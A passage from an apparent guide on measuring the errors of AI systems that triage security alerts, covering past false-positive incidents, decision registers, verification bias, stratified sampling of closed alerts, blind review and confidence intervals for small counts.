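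The severity of an error depends heavily on what the software does with its verdict. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) warned that an April 2010 update to McAfee's antivirus software misidentified svchost.exe, a file that Windows can't run without, as a virus on Windows XP computers. The software quarantined the file, which sent computers into a loop of restarts, according to Microsoft (2010). McAfee said that the update hit 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. But Prince's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (2010) reported that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island were turning away patients without traumatic injuries, and that the problem had also affected the Kentucky state police.

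In November 2025 Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, also raised false alarms about the Windows file svchost.exe. Computers displayed repeated notifications and some webcams may have stopped working, according to York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025). Unlike McAfee's error, these false alarms did not stop computers from starting.

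Two Defender errors also differed in how easily they could be reversed. On 13 January 2023, a faulty update caused a rule meant to stop malicious Office macros to delete files, mostly the shortcuts people use to open programs. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that the error affected only customers who had set the rule to block. Microsoft's corrected update stopped the deletions but didn't restore the shortcuts. The company published scripts that could recreate them for many of the affected programs, and it was still revising its instructions ten days later. In 2026, Defender wrongly quarantined two DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to decide which websites and programs to trust. The next update restored them, according to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026). Removing a root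 certificate is potentially more serious than removing a shortcut, but the certificate error was much easier to reverse.

Undoing an action sometimes leaves most of the harm in place. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other companies' software. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Railway's monitoring detected the first failures at 22:10 and Google restored access at 22:29. But the outage lasted about eight hours because Railway had to recover disks, computers and network connections separately. It also spread to customers whose software ran outside Google Cloud, because Railway's network depended on a routing service hosted on Google Cloud. At the peak, nobody could reach any customer's software in any region.

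This account comes from Railway, which blames its own design for letting one suspension spread so far. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it, so it isn't certain that a security check caused it. The case is still a reason not to measure reversibility by how quickly someone can lift a suspension, because that measure would put the length of this mistake at less than 20 minutes.

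Time to correct can be long even when the remedy is simple. In February 2026 a new rule for detecting malicious links caused Microsoft's email service to quarantine legitimate messages. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) reports that the incident lasted from 5 to 12 February and that the company released the messages. A week's delay might do harm if the message concerned a contract or a medical appointment, but not if it was a newsletter. The technology company Mechdyne describes a delay with a different cause. Security software had quarantined some of its machines over a suspicious file. Staff suspected a false positive but rightly kept the machines offline until the file's supplier confirmed it, because someone could have tampered with the file. That extra downtime was part of the harm caused by the wrong quarantine.

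A wrong action can also lock out the people who would correct it. In April 2025 Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, blocked accounts at many organisations after false alerts about leaked passwords. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* says that Microsoft attributed the alerts to an internal logging error. An administrator who was locked out describes the experience in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). If a company has only one or two administrators, suspending them could leave nobody able to restore the other accounts.

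### Applying the test to the example month

Each use case has at least two outcomes, and the SOC should test them separately because acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act cause different harm. The table adds a fourth use case, alerts about administrators' accounts. Suppose the company lets the system close these alerts or pass them to an analyst, but not suspend the accounts.

| Outcome, if wrong | Severity | Can the SOC undo the harm? | Reach | Time to correct | High-impact? |
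|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a harmless email | Delay | Usually | One person | Hours or days | No |
| Deliver a malicious email | Possible theft of a password | Often, if caught early | One person at first | Minutes or hours | No |
| Suspend an innocent employee | Lost working time | Mostly | One person | Hours | No |
| Leave an intruder's account active | Theft of emails and files | No | The employee and anyone named in the files | Minutes or hours | Yes |
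| Isolate a harmless server | A service stops | Partly | Everyone who uses the service | Minutes | Yes |
| Leave an attacked server connected | Theft or destruction of data | Rarely | The server's users and other machines | Minutes or hours | Yes |
| Close a real alert about an administrator | Control of the company's systems | Rarely | The whole company | Unknown | Yes |

Closing the administrator's alert is the clearest case, although it looks like the mildest action in the table. An intruder with an administrator's powers can create new accounts and switch off security software. Closing the alert also ends the investigation, so a mistake gets corrected only if another alert arrives later. By contrast, passing a harmless alert to an analyst wastes perhaps an hour of their time.

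Delivering a malicious email is the hardest decision to classify. Many serious attacks begin with one, but the recipient still has to open it, and later checks on logins and servers may stop the intruder. A company without those later checks should mark delivery as high-impact, but the label would then cover so many decisions that it wouldn't help anyone choose which to examine. In the example month, 1,060 of the system's 101,200 decisions, or about 1%, were high-impact (860 accounts left active and 200 server decisions). Adding the 90,110 emails it delivered would raise the share to 90%.

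The marks describe typical cases, and the SOC needs to write down the exceptions. Suspending an employee's account isn't usually high-impact, but it could be if the employee is a hospital's on-call doctor. Davis describes a hypothetical AI system that mistakes urgent maintenance during an outage for an attack, disables critical accounts and blocks production systems. Scale can also matter. Quarantining one email isn't high-impact, but a faulty rule that quarantines thousands might be, as Microsoft's customers found in February 2026. As a safeguard, the SOC can treat actions with the same cause as one high-impact decision once they pass a set number, such as 100 emails or five accounts in an hour. These limits are only a starting point, and each SOC should set its own based on how much disruption its help desk could absorb.

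### A sample register entry

A decision register keeps these choices in one place, with one entry per use case. The SOC records the date of every change to an entry. If it moves a boundary between use cases, it should also recalculate earlier months under the new definition. Otherwise the trend line could improve just because the difficult cases moved to another use case. Recalculation requires stored details of each decision, so the entry also lists what to store. The details below are invented, like the rest of the example month.

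| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use case | Server isolation |
| Trigger | Endpoint software raises an alert on a server |
| Evidence | Running programs, changed files, network connections, file-reputation data |
| Possible actions | Isolate the server, or leave it connected |
| Affected | The server, the people who use it and any service that depends on it |
| Excluded | Laptops, because isolating one usually affects only one person |
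| Unit of counting | One decision per server per investigation, with a changed verdict counted as a new decision |
| Likely causes of error | Planned maintenance, wrong reputation data, software updates that alter system files |
| Isolate | High-impact: stops a shared service, and dependent services may not recover when the server reconnects |
| Leave connected | High-impact: an intruder could steal or destroy data that the company can't recover |
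| How to reverse an isolation | Reconnect the server, restart dependent services, then confirm with their users that they work |
| Time to correct | 15 minutes for payroll and customer-facing servers, two hours for others |
| Stored with each decision | Time, server, detection rule, software version, evidence, action, and any cause shared with other decisions |
| Owners | SOC manager and head of server operations |
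| Boundary last changed | Before the first month of measurement |

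## Finding out which decisions were wrong

A register of decisions doesn't show which were wrong, so the SOC also needs ground truth, the best available finding of whether each case was a threat. In the example month, the SOC eventually learned the truth about every case, but a real SOC learns it about only some, mostly those in which the system took action.

### Why missed threats stay hidden

People usually notice when the system takes a wrong action. An employee who can't log in calls the help desk, and an analyst who opens an escalated alert can see that it was harmless. But if the system leaves an employee's account active while an intruder is using it, the employee notices nothing, and no analyst looks at the case because the system has closed it.

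Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It occurs when a test's result affects whether anyone checks the diagnosis, for example if only patients with a positive scan have a biopsy. The scan then seems to miss almost no disease, because nobody looks for disease in patients with a negative scan.

In the example month, the system suspended 140 accounts, 45 of which had intruders, and left 860 active, five of which had intruders. Suppose the SOC checks every suspended account but only one in ten of the active ones. The 86 active accounts it checks will include, on average, 0.5 accounts with intruders and 85.5 harmless ones.

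| | All cases | Checked cases only |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 5 / 50 = 10% | 0.5 / 45.5 = 1.1% |
| False positive rate | 95 / 950 = 10% | 95 / 180.5 = 53% |

Partial checking makes the measured false negative rate nine times lower than the true rate and the measured false positive rate five times higher. If the SOC checked none of the active accounts, it would measure a false negative rate of 0% no matter how many intruders the system missed.

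### Where a SOC can get ground truth

| Source | Errors it finds | Errors it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' verdicts on escalated alerts | False positives | Everything the system closed | Little, since analysts already do this work |
| User reports | Wrong suspensions and isolations, some phishing emails | Errors that users don't notice | Users' time, and harm that has already happened |
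| Later incidents | Missed threats that did visible damage | Failed attacks and intruders nobody ever discovers | The damage, and months of delay |
| Second review of randomly chosen closed alerts | Missed threats of any kind that raised an alert | Threats that the reviewers don't recognise either | Many hours of analysts' time |
| Simulated attacks | Missed threats of the simulated kinds | Other kinds of attack, and most false positives | Specialists' time, and some risk to live systems |

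Analysts' verdicts are the easiest evidence to collect, but an alert that an analyst can't confirm as a threat isn't necessarily harmless. Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX against the final verdicts of analysts in working SOCs. Their "non-actionable" label covers expected behaviour, flawed detection rules and bad data, but also cases where the analyst had too little evidence to decide, some of which could be real threats. A SOC should store these undetermined cases separately and calculate each error rate twice, once counting them as harmless and once as threats.

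User reports are a good way to find wrong suspensions but a poor way to find dangerous emails that were delivered. Employees fooled by a phishing email don't recognise it as one, so the most harmful deliveries may go unreported. The number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is. The SOC can treat that number as a minimum count of errors but can't calculate an error rate from it.

After an intrusion is discovered, the SOC can search the alerts that the system closed for earlier ones about the same attacker. Brigida (2025), in *How to Measure SOC Efficiency and Performance (Lessons from the Frontlines)*, recommends tracking reversed verdicts and points where the SOC could have detected an attacker but didn't. Brigida runs SOC operations at the security company Expel, where his team treats an incident that raised only one alert as a near miss, because one wrong decision would have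 hidden it.

Missed threats can take a long time to discover. Wei and colleagues cite an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, so the number of known misses from January could still be rising in August. A fair comparison between months allows the same amount of time for discovery. Suppose the SOC knows of two misses from January at the end of that month and six by the end of August, when it also knows of two from August. August's two should be compared with the two known at the end of January, because August's misses have had only a month to come to light. Comparing them with the later count of six would make the system seem to have improved. To make fair comparisons, the SOC has to record the date of each discovery and keep its records for at least as long as discoveries usually take.

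### Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts

The most direct way to find missed threats is to have analysts investigate a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose a system closes 10,000 alerts in a month and escalates others, and analysts confirm 60 real threats among those escalated. The SOC's analysts then investigate 500 randomly chosen closed alerts and find two real threats.

1. Two threats in 500 closures is 0.4%, so 99.6% of the sampled closures were right.
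2. At the same rate, all 10,000 closures contain about 40 missed threats.
3. Adding the 60 that the system caught gives about 100 real threats.
4. The system missed about 40 of those 100, so its false negative rate is about 40%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two finds. The 99.6% and 40% figures can both be true because the first is a share of closures and the second is a share of threats.

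Statisticians call the share of closures that were right the negative predictive value. Tsegai and colleagues define both measures, and their results show that the two can differ widely. Going by its published scores, the best of the five existing designs they tested was right in about 92% of its closures but missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

A buyer should ask what a vendor's accuracy percentage is a percentage of. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025), for example, could mean that 99.93% of the alerts the system closed as benign were benign. The system would then miss seven threats in every 10,000 closures. Its false negative rate would be 1% at a SOC where it caught 693 threats for every 10,000 closures, but 50% at one where it caught seven.

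Practitioners' guidance can leave out the same step. *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a procedure published on a personal project site, recommends checking a small random sample of closed alerts every day and tracks the "Auto-Closed Alert Reversal Rate". If a SOC calculates this as the share of checked closures that reviewers reverse, the rate would be 0.4% in the example. To get the false negative rate, the SOC also has to count the threats that the system caught.

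Kohgadai's survey gives 75 minutes for a thorough investigation. At that rate, 500 reviews would take 625 hours, or about a month of full-time work for four analysts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports that in routine triage, analysts at the security company Sophos label most alerts within 16 minutes. At 16 minutes each, the same reviews would take 133 hours, but a quick look could easily repeat the mistake that the review is meant to find.

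Brigida would rather have AI tools check all the work against written quality criteria than have people check a random sample. This costs less per alert, but the checker may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Tsegai and colleagues tested five designs that all used the same language model. Of the 91 attack alerts that the best design missed, 65 were caught by at least one of the other four, and 26 were missed by all five. Two of the designs also reviewed their own verdicts, and both got worse, with one correcting 16 errors but introducing 79 and the other correcting 25 but introducing 132. A second AI system can therefore help choose which closed alerts people should review, but the SOC still needs a random sample to estimate how many threats both systems miss.

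### Sampling high-impact closures more heavily

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 closed alerts concerned administrators' accounts, where closing a real alert is a high-impact mistake. A simple random sample of 500 would include about 20 of these, and those 20 would probably include no missed threats even if there were eight among the 400. The SOC can instead use stratified sampling, dividing the closures into groups and sampling each group at a different rate.

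| Closed alerts | Total | Reviewed | Weight | Threats found | Estimated missed | Caught | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators' accounts | 400 | 200 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| All others | 9,600 | 300 | 32 | 1 | 32 | 56 | 36% |
| Together | 10,000 | 500 | | 5 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The weight is the number of closed alerts that each reviewed alert represents. For administrators' accounts it is 400 / 200 = 2, and for the others it is 9,600 / 300 = 32. In general,

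estimated missed threats = sum over groups of (closed alerts / reviewed alerts) × threats found.

If the SOC left out the weights, it would see five threats in 500 reviews, or 1%, and estimate 100 missed threats instead of 40, because administrators' accounts make up 40% of the reviews but only 4% of the closures. Sampling one group more heavily also makes the estimate for the rest less precise. Each threat found among the other alerts now adds 32 to the estimated total, compared with 20 in the simple random sample.

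A SOC can also sample more of the decisions that the system made with little evidence. A search may return nothing only because the agent searched for the wrong thing. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the five existing designs sometimes dismissed an alert after all their searches returned no records. About 18% of the alerts dismissed this way were real attacks, compared with about 9% of the other dismissed alerts.

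Every closed alert needs at least a small chance of being selected for review. If the SOC never reviews newsletters, its estimate will omit any threats the system missed in them. The SOC should also store the group and sampling rate with each reviewed alert, because it will need both to calculate the weights later.

### When reviewers disagree

Real threats are so rare among closed alerts that even a small reviewer error rate can distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly labelled 1% of the harmless closures as threats, the sample of 500 would contain about five false threats as well as the two real ones, and the estimate would rise from 40 missed threats to 140. A second analyst should therefore check every closure labelled as a threat. Reviewers can also overlook threats, as the 83% accuracy of Moosmann and colleagues' participants suggests. If they recognise only four in five, finding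 two in the sample implies 50 missed threats instead of 40.

A SOC can measure how consistent its reviewers are by having two of them label the same alerts separately. The share of alerts on which they agree is misleading for the same reason as accuracy. Suppose each reviewer labels four of the 500 alerts as threats, but they have only two of those alerts in common. They agree on 496 alerts, or 99.2%, but disagree on four of the six that at least one of them labeled a threat.

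Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two reviewers who each chose four alerts at random to label as threats would agree 98.4% of the time, so kappa here is about 0.50.

A more senior analyst can then settle the four disputed alerts, perhaps by asking the account's owner what they were doing. Some disputes may have no answer. Tsegai and colleagues found that three of their 225 attack alerts came from log lines identical to harmless ones, apart from the time and the process number. If two of the four stay undetermined and the other two prove harmless, the SOC has two confirmed finds and two possible ones. It should report a range of 40 to 80 missed threats, or a false negative rate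 of 40% to 57%.

### Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers

Reviewers who see the AI's verdict first may adopt it, and comparing the system with their labels then partly compares it with itself. If seeing the verdict made reviewers overlook one of the two threats in the sample, the estimated false negative rate would fall from 40% to 25%.

Evidence for this effect comes from people who label text. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers identify themes in excerpts from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Using these labels as ground truth significantly raised the model's measured performance. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' average agreement with a model also rose,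 from 43.9% to 71.5%, when they could see its suggestions.

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), by contrast, judged the bias negligible. Its annotators accepted fewer suggestions from the less accurate models, but those who received suggestions from different personalised models gradually diverged in the labels they chose. None of these experiments involved security alerts, which have a definite right answer more often than themes in a conversation do, so the effect in a SOC may be smaller. But hiding the verdict takes little effort, and any bias would make the system look better than it is.

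A SOC can organise a blind review as follows.

1. Mix the sampled closures with escalated alerts, so that reviewers can't guess the system's verdict from the fact that an alert is in their queue.
2. Hide the system's verdict, score and written summary.
3. Let reviewers search the logs themselves, because the system may have closed the alert after a poor search.
4. Record each reviewer's verdict before showing them the system's.
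5. Let reviewers change their verdict afterwards, but keep both versions.

The last step is useful because the system may have found evidence that the reviewer overlooked. The form in *AI Decision Review Guidelines* reverses the order, listing the AI's decision and confidence before asking the analyst whether the decision was correct. A SOC could keep the form but ask for the analyst's own verdict first. Blind review also lets a SOC test reviewers by planting known errors in the queue.

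### AACT and its 1.36% false negative rate

AACT is one of the few triage systems whose developers sampled closed alerts in a working SOC. Two of its three developers work for Sophos, which monitors other companies' networks for attacks. AACT predicts whether a Sophos analyst would add an alert to an investigation, mainly from what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month. If the predicted probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert. It processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them.

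To measure AACT's errors, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. The sample represents each category of alert equally, so that rare categories appear too. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36% from this sampling. Sophos also excludes from the training data any alerts that AACT closed, so the model doesn't learn from its own decisions.

The researchers don't say what the 1.36% is a share of. In their separate test on public data, the false negative rate is 100% minus recall, so it is a share of the alerts that AACT should have kept. But a sample of closures shows only what share of closures were wrong. Calculating the false negative rate also requires the number of alerts that AACT correctly kept. The difference between the two readings is large. In the six months of data that the researchers used to develop the model, analysts investigated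 13.5% of alerts. If the same share applied to the 3.1 million, the two readings would give these rough figures.

| If 1.36% is a share of | Wrongly closed alerts | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that analysts would investigate | About 5,800 | 1.36% |
| Closed alerts | About 25,700 | About 5.8% |

Turcotte and colleagues say the errors amount to less than one wrongly closed alert per client per week. This is consistent with both readings if Sophos had more than about 1,000 clients. The paper doesn't mention weighting the sample to match the real mix of alerts. Without weights, rare categories would count too heavily, which could make the measured error rate too high or too low.

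Another limitation is that the labels record what analysts chose to investigate. Sophos immediately labels an alert as benign if an analyst doesn't add it to an investigation, so a threat that both AACT and the analyst miss counts as a correct closure. Sophos's alert screen can show analysts AACT's score and the reasons for it. The paper doesn't state whether Sophos hid the score on sampled alerts, so the review may not have been blind.

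A system can miss an alert and still catch the attack behind it. In all but two cases, the security event behind a wrongly closed alert also produced other alerts that AACT classified correctly. Turcotte and colleagues reasonably conclude that AACT misses a smaller share of incidents than of alerts. They attribute the two exceptions to AACT having learned from alerts that analysts had mislabelled. These findings cover only the misses that Sophos found.

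The researchers also tested AACT on past alerts. At one threshold it removed 34% of alerts from the queue with a false negative rate of 1.5%. This follows the advice of Ndichu and colleagues to judge a filter by how much it shortens the queue at a fixed false negative rate, on data newer than its training data. However, the researchers excluded 728,834 of the original 1,202,868 alerts because the live system had already closed them. This sensibly avoided training AACT on its own output, but it introduced verification bias, because the 1.5% leaves out any threats among the excluded alerts. The live sample is therefore better evidence than this test, even though the sample's denominator is unclear.

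### Simulated and recorded attacks

In a simulated attack, the SOC knows the right answer because its own staff or contractors play the intruder and record each step. The SOC then checks whether the system detected each one. This is especially useful for server isolation, where the example month had only 20 real threats. The SOC should report these results separately from the real ones because it chose which attacks to simulate. It should also make sure that the system can't recognise a test from a familiar account name or address.

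Researchers often replay recorded attacks instead, as in *SIR-Bench* (2026). The Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) recorded staged attacks on eight test networks, and three research groups have tested triage systems on data from those recordings.

| System | Main information available | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | Its own searches of the logs | 3.1% of attack alerts |
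| AACT (Turcotte and colleagues) | Correct labels for earlier alerts | 9.0% of attack alerts |
| DeepCase (tested by Turcotte and colleagues) | Sequences of alerts, and labels for similar sequences | 33.0% of attack alerts |
| Five existing agent designs (Tsegai and colleagues) | Their own searches of the logs | 40.4% to 70.2% of attack alerts |
| S1, a model tested in *CT0* (2026) | Alert types and approximate counts | 94.0% of groups of attack alerts |

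The rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different samples and gave the systems different information. AACT had a large advantage because the researchers assumed that a correct label for each alert would arrive within 16 minutes, but real analysts make mistakes. Even a simple rule based on how often each type of alert had been malicious missed only 12.4%.

DeepCase's result depends on how researchers count undecided alerts. On average, DeepCase gave no verdict on 8,558 of 127,152 alerts, and 6,389 of those undecided alerts were attacks. Turcotte and colleagues counted these attacks as missed, which gives the 33.0% in the table. Leaving out the undecided alerts would have given 6.8%. A SOC whose system can leave alerts undecided should count an undecided attack as missed if nobody reviews it, and as caught if an analyst recognises it.

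*CT0* tested how well S1 chose alerts for a team that could review only about a quarter of them. It combined almost 1.6 million alerts into 47,064 groups, each from one computer, one type of alert and one five-minute period. S1 chose 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. Ranking the groups by their number of alerts would have included 42.4%, and a random choice would have included about a quarter. S1 was therefore worse than chance at choosing attacks for analysts to review, at least with so little information about each alert.

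The miss rate is lower when counted by attack stage instead of by alert group. Another model in the same test kept only 5.7% of the attack groups, but these came from 21 of the 48 attack stages, so it missed 94% of the groups but 56% of the stages. The stage figure is more relevant if one alert is enough to make an analyst investigate the whole stage. If the system closes alerts about separate accounts or machines, the group figure is more relevant, because each wrong closure could leave an intruder in place.

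## Estimating error rates from few decisions

The main objection to splitting results by use case is that the most serious decisions are often the rarest, so their error rates are the least certain. In the example month, there were 10,000 malicious emails but only 20 attacks on servers, of which the system missed six, or 30%.

The 30% miss rate is exact for the month, because the SOC in the example learned the truth about every case. But next month's risk depends on the underlying rate, the share of such attacks the system would miss in the long run if nothing changed. Twenty attacks are a small sample for estimating that rate.

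### Confidence intervals for the example month

A 95% confidence interval is a range of underlying rates that are reasonably consistent with the observed count. If a SOC calculated such an interval every month, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying rate. The Wilson formula works well for the small counts that SOCs often have:

limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

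Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the missed attacks on servers, p is 0.3 and n is 20, so the limits are (0.396 − 0.223) / 1.192 = 15% and (0.396 + 0.223) / 1.192 = 52%. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when there are no errors because it gives an interval of 0% to 0%.

| Rate | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
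| Email, false positives | 90 of 90,000 (0.1%) | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| Email, false negatives | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Accounts, false positives | 95 of 950 (10%) | 8% to 12% |
| Accounts, false negatives | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4% to 21% |
| Servers, false positives | 36 of 180 (20%) | 15% to 26% |
| Servers, false negatives | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15% to 52% |
| All together, false negatives | 211 of 10,070 (2.1%) | 1.8% to 2.4% |

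The server intervals are wide, as the objection says, but that isn't a reason for the SOC to go back to the pooled rate. Even the bottom of the server interval, 15%, is six times the top of the pooled interval. The SOC can't tell whether the system misses one server attack in six or one in two, but it can be fairly sure that the system misses more than one in 50.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and security errors often aren't. If one maintenance job caused 24 of the 36 wrong isolations, those 24 are closer to one piece of evidence than to 24. If the 180 harmless servers came from only 60 unrelated situations, with the same 20% error rate, using 60 for n would widen the interval from 15–26% to 12–32%.

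### An interval for the sample of closed alerts

In the earlier sample, analysts reviewed 500 of 10,000 closed alerts and found two missed threats, which implied about 40 in total. With so few missed threats found, a cautious SOC can use the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which comes from two calculations.

1. For the upper limit, find the rate at which a sample of 500 would contain two or fewer missed threats only 2.5% of the time. That rate is about 144 in 10,000.
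2. For the lower limit, find the rate at which the sample would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time. That rate is about 5 in 10,000.

The 10,000 closures therefore contain between 5 and 144 missed threats. Since the system caught 60, its false negative rate for the month is between about 8% and 71%. The best single estimate is 40%, but a SOC that published it without the range would imply that it knew the rate far more precisely than it did.

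Reviewing more closures narrows the range slowly. If analysts reviewed 2,000 closures and found eight missed threats, the range for total missed threats would narrow to between 17 and 79, or a false negative rate of 22% to 57%. At 75 minutes each, those reviews would take 2,500 hours.

### What zero errors can prove

Suppose the system had isolated none of the harmless servers in its first 20 decisions about them. If its underlying false positive rate were e, the chance of n decisions in a row without an error would be (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

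upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

For 20 decisions the bound is 14%. A system that wrongly isolates one harmless server in seven would get through 20 of them without a mistake about 5% of the time. (The bound puts the whole 5% on one side because only the upper limit is in question. The two-sided exact interval would go up to 17%.)

| Decisions without an error | Highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence |
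|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Supporting a claim that the error rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 decisions without an error, or about 470 with one error. The company in the example assesses 180 harmless servers a month, so it could test such a claim about false positives in under two months. It would need 15 months for false negatives, because it sees only 20 attacks on servers a month.

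Product tests can be much smaller. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Test 2026* tested a ManageEngine endpoint detection product on five scenarios of harmless administrative work, and the product handled all five appropriately. That result is compatible with an error rate as high as 45%.

### "Zero false positives" in MITRE's tests

The best-known public tests of such products are the ATT&CK Evaluations by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE's staff imitate known groups of attackers on a test network and record which steps each product detects or blocks. In 2024 they added harmless actions that imitate normal business activity. An alert that identifies one of these actions as malicious counts as a false positive in the detection tests, as does blocking one in the protection tests.

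Palo Alto Networks, which took part in 2024, advertises "zero false positives" in prevention. Its *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* counts 20 harmless sub-steps in the detection tests and 28 in the protection tests, while its blog post *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* gives 20 and 30. Both sets of counts come from the vendor, and the difference between them hardly matters. Zero errors in 28 actions is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 10%, and zero in 30 with a rate of up to 9.5%. In the example month, account suspension had a rate of 10% and locked out 95 innocent employees.

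Chance also produces some perfect scores when many products take the same test. A product that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions has a 24% chance of handling 28 of them without an error. If all 19 products in the 2024 round had taken the protection test and had that error rate, four or five would probably have made no errors, and their vendors could each have advertised a perfect score.

The same test is much better at exposing a bad product. If a product wrongly blocked 10 of the 28 actions, the Wilson interval would be 21% to 54%, which rules out a low error rate. William Booth, who runs the evaluations, said that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*.

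In the 2025 round, CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives. Its announcement omits the number of harmless actions the product faced, so a buyer can't calculate the bound. According to a footnote on CrowdStrike's results page, its detection results come from the "configuration change run". If the zero for the detection tests also comes from that run, it is weaker evidence than the bound implies, because the calculation is valid only if nobody adjusted the system after a first attempt at the same test.

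A buyer also needs to know which tests a claim of zero false positives covers. Cybereason claims "100% accuracy with zero false positives" for the same round. But *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by the research firm Forrester, reports that one of the seven protection tests consisted entirely of harmless activity and that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos all blocked some of it. Both could be true if Cybereason means only the detection tests. The South Korean vendor AhnLab had the opposite pattern. Its *Achieving 100% Protections in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Round 7* reports that it blocked nothing in the harmless protection test but was only about 90% accurate on the harmless sub-steps in the detection tests. AhnLab could have advertised zero false positives by citing only the protection test.

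### Longer windows

The simplest remedy for small numbers is to wait for more decisions. If the system kept missing 30% of attacks on servers, the interval would narrow as follows.

| Period | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% |
| Three months | 18 of 60 | 20% to 43% |
| Twelve months | 72 of 240 | 25% to 36% |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases. A long window also averages over any change in the error rate. Suppose the system missed 20% of attacks for nine months (36 of 180) and then 60% for the last three (36 of 60). The yearly total is again 72 of 240. The SOC would report 30%, with an interval of 25% to 36%, although the rate was never in that range during the year and is now 60%.

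A SOC can limit this problem by publishing a rolling twelve-month rate next to the latest three months.

### Simulated cases

A SOC that sees 20 server attacks a month could simulate 100 more in a week. Suppose the system misses ten of the simulated attacks. Adding these to the real cases, of which it missed six, gives 16 missed out of 120, or 13%, with an interval of 8% to 21%. This interval is much narrower than the one from real attacks alone, but it describes a mix of mostly simulated attacks and excludes the 30% miss rate observed in real ones.

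A set of simulated cases can contain fewer independent cases than its size suggests. In *SIR-Bench*, Amazon's agent missed 14 of 475 threats, which gives an interval of 1.8% to 4.9% for the miss rate if the cases are independent. But each incident pattern supplies about six of the cases. If the agent always succeeded or failed on a whole pattern at once, there would be only about 77 independent threats, and the interval would be roughly 1% to 10%. The correct interval is probably somewhere between these two. The developers also averaged their results over ten runs, with standard deviations of one to three percentage points. Those figures measure how much the agent's answers vary on the same cases, so even many more runs would not show how it would do on different incidents.

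The way people build test cases can also make them too easy. The harmless cases in SIR-Bench had to look suspicious enough to raise an alert but turn out to be clearly harmless on investigation, while real SOCs also get cases that stay ambiguous. In 2025, MITRE dropped a protection test in which the attacker altered trust settings in a login system. Forrester says MITRE did so because legitimate administration was hard to tell from malicious actions. That was a sensible decision for a fair test, but an AI system that handles administrators' accounts has to make that distinction.

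Tests can also be too hard. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that the 2024 protection tests used what MITRE calls micro-emulations, short series of related techniques that attackers often use together. Microsoft objected that these tests started with a highly privileged user and trusted applications, which removed the earlier signs that its software uses to tell an attack from normal work. Microsoft has an interest in discounting tests it took part in, but the objection is reasonable because a system given only the last few steps of an attack may miss it even if it would have caught the whole sequence.

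### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines a small use case's own rate with the average rate of similar use cases. Suppose the company also lets the system disconnect laptops, office workstations and test machines, and it misses 12% of attacks on those. The estimate for servers is

estimate = (errors + m × group rate) / (cases + m),

where m is the number of cases that the group's average counts for. If m is 28, the estimate for servers is (6 + 28 × 0.12) / (20 + 28) = 19.5%, well below the 30% observed. A use case with 400 threats would hardly move, because 28 extra cases are few beside 400. With m at zero, each use case keeps its own rate. As m grows, every estimate approaches the group rate.

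The value of m should depend on how much the underlying rates of the use cases differ. One common choice is

m = g(1 − g)/s² − 1,

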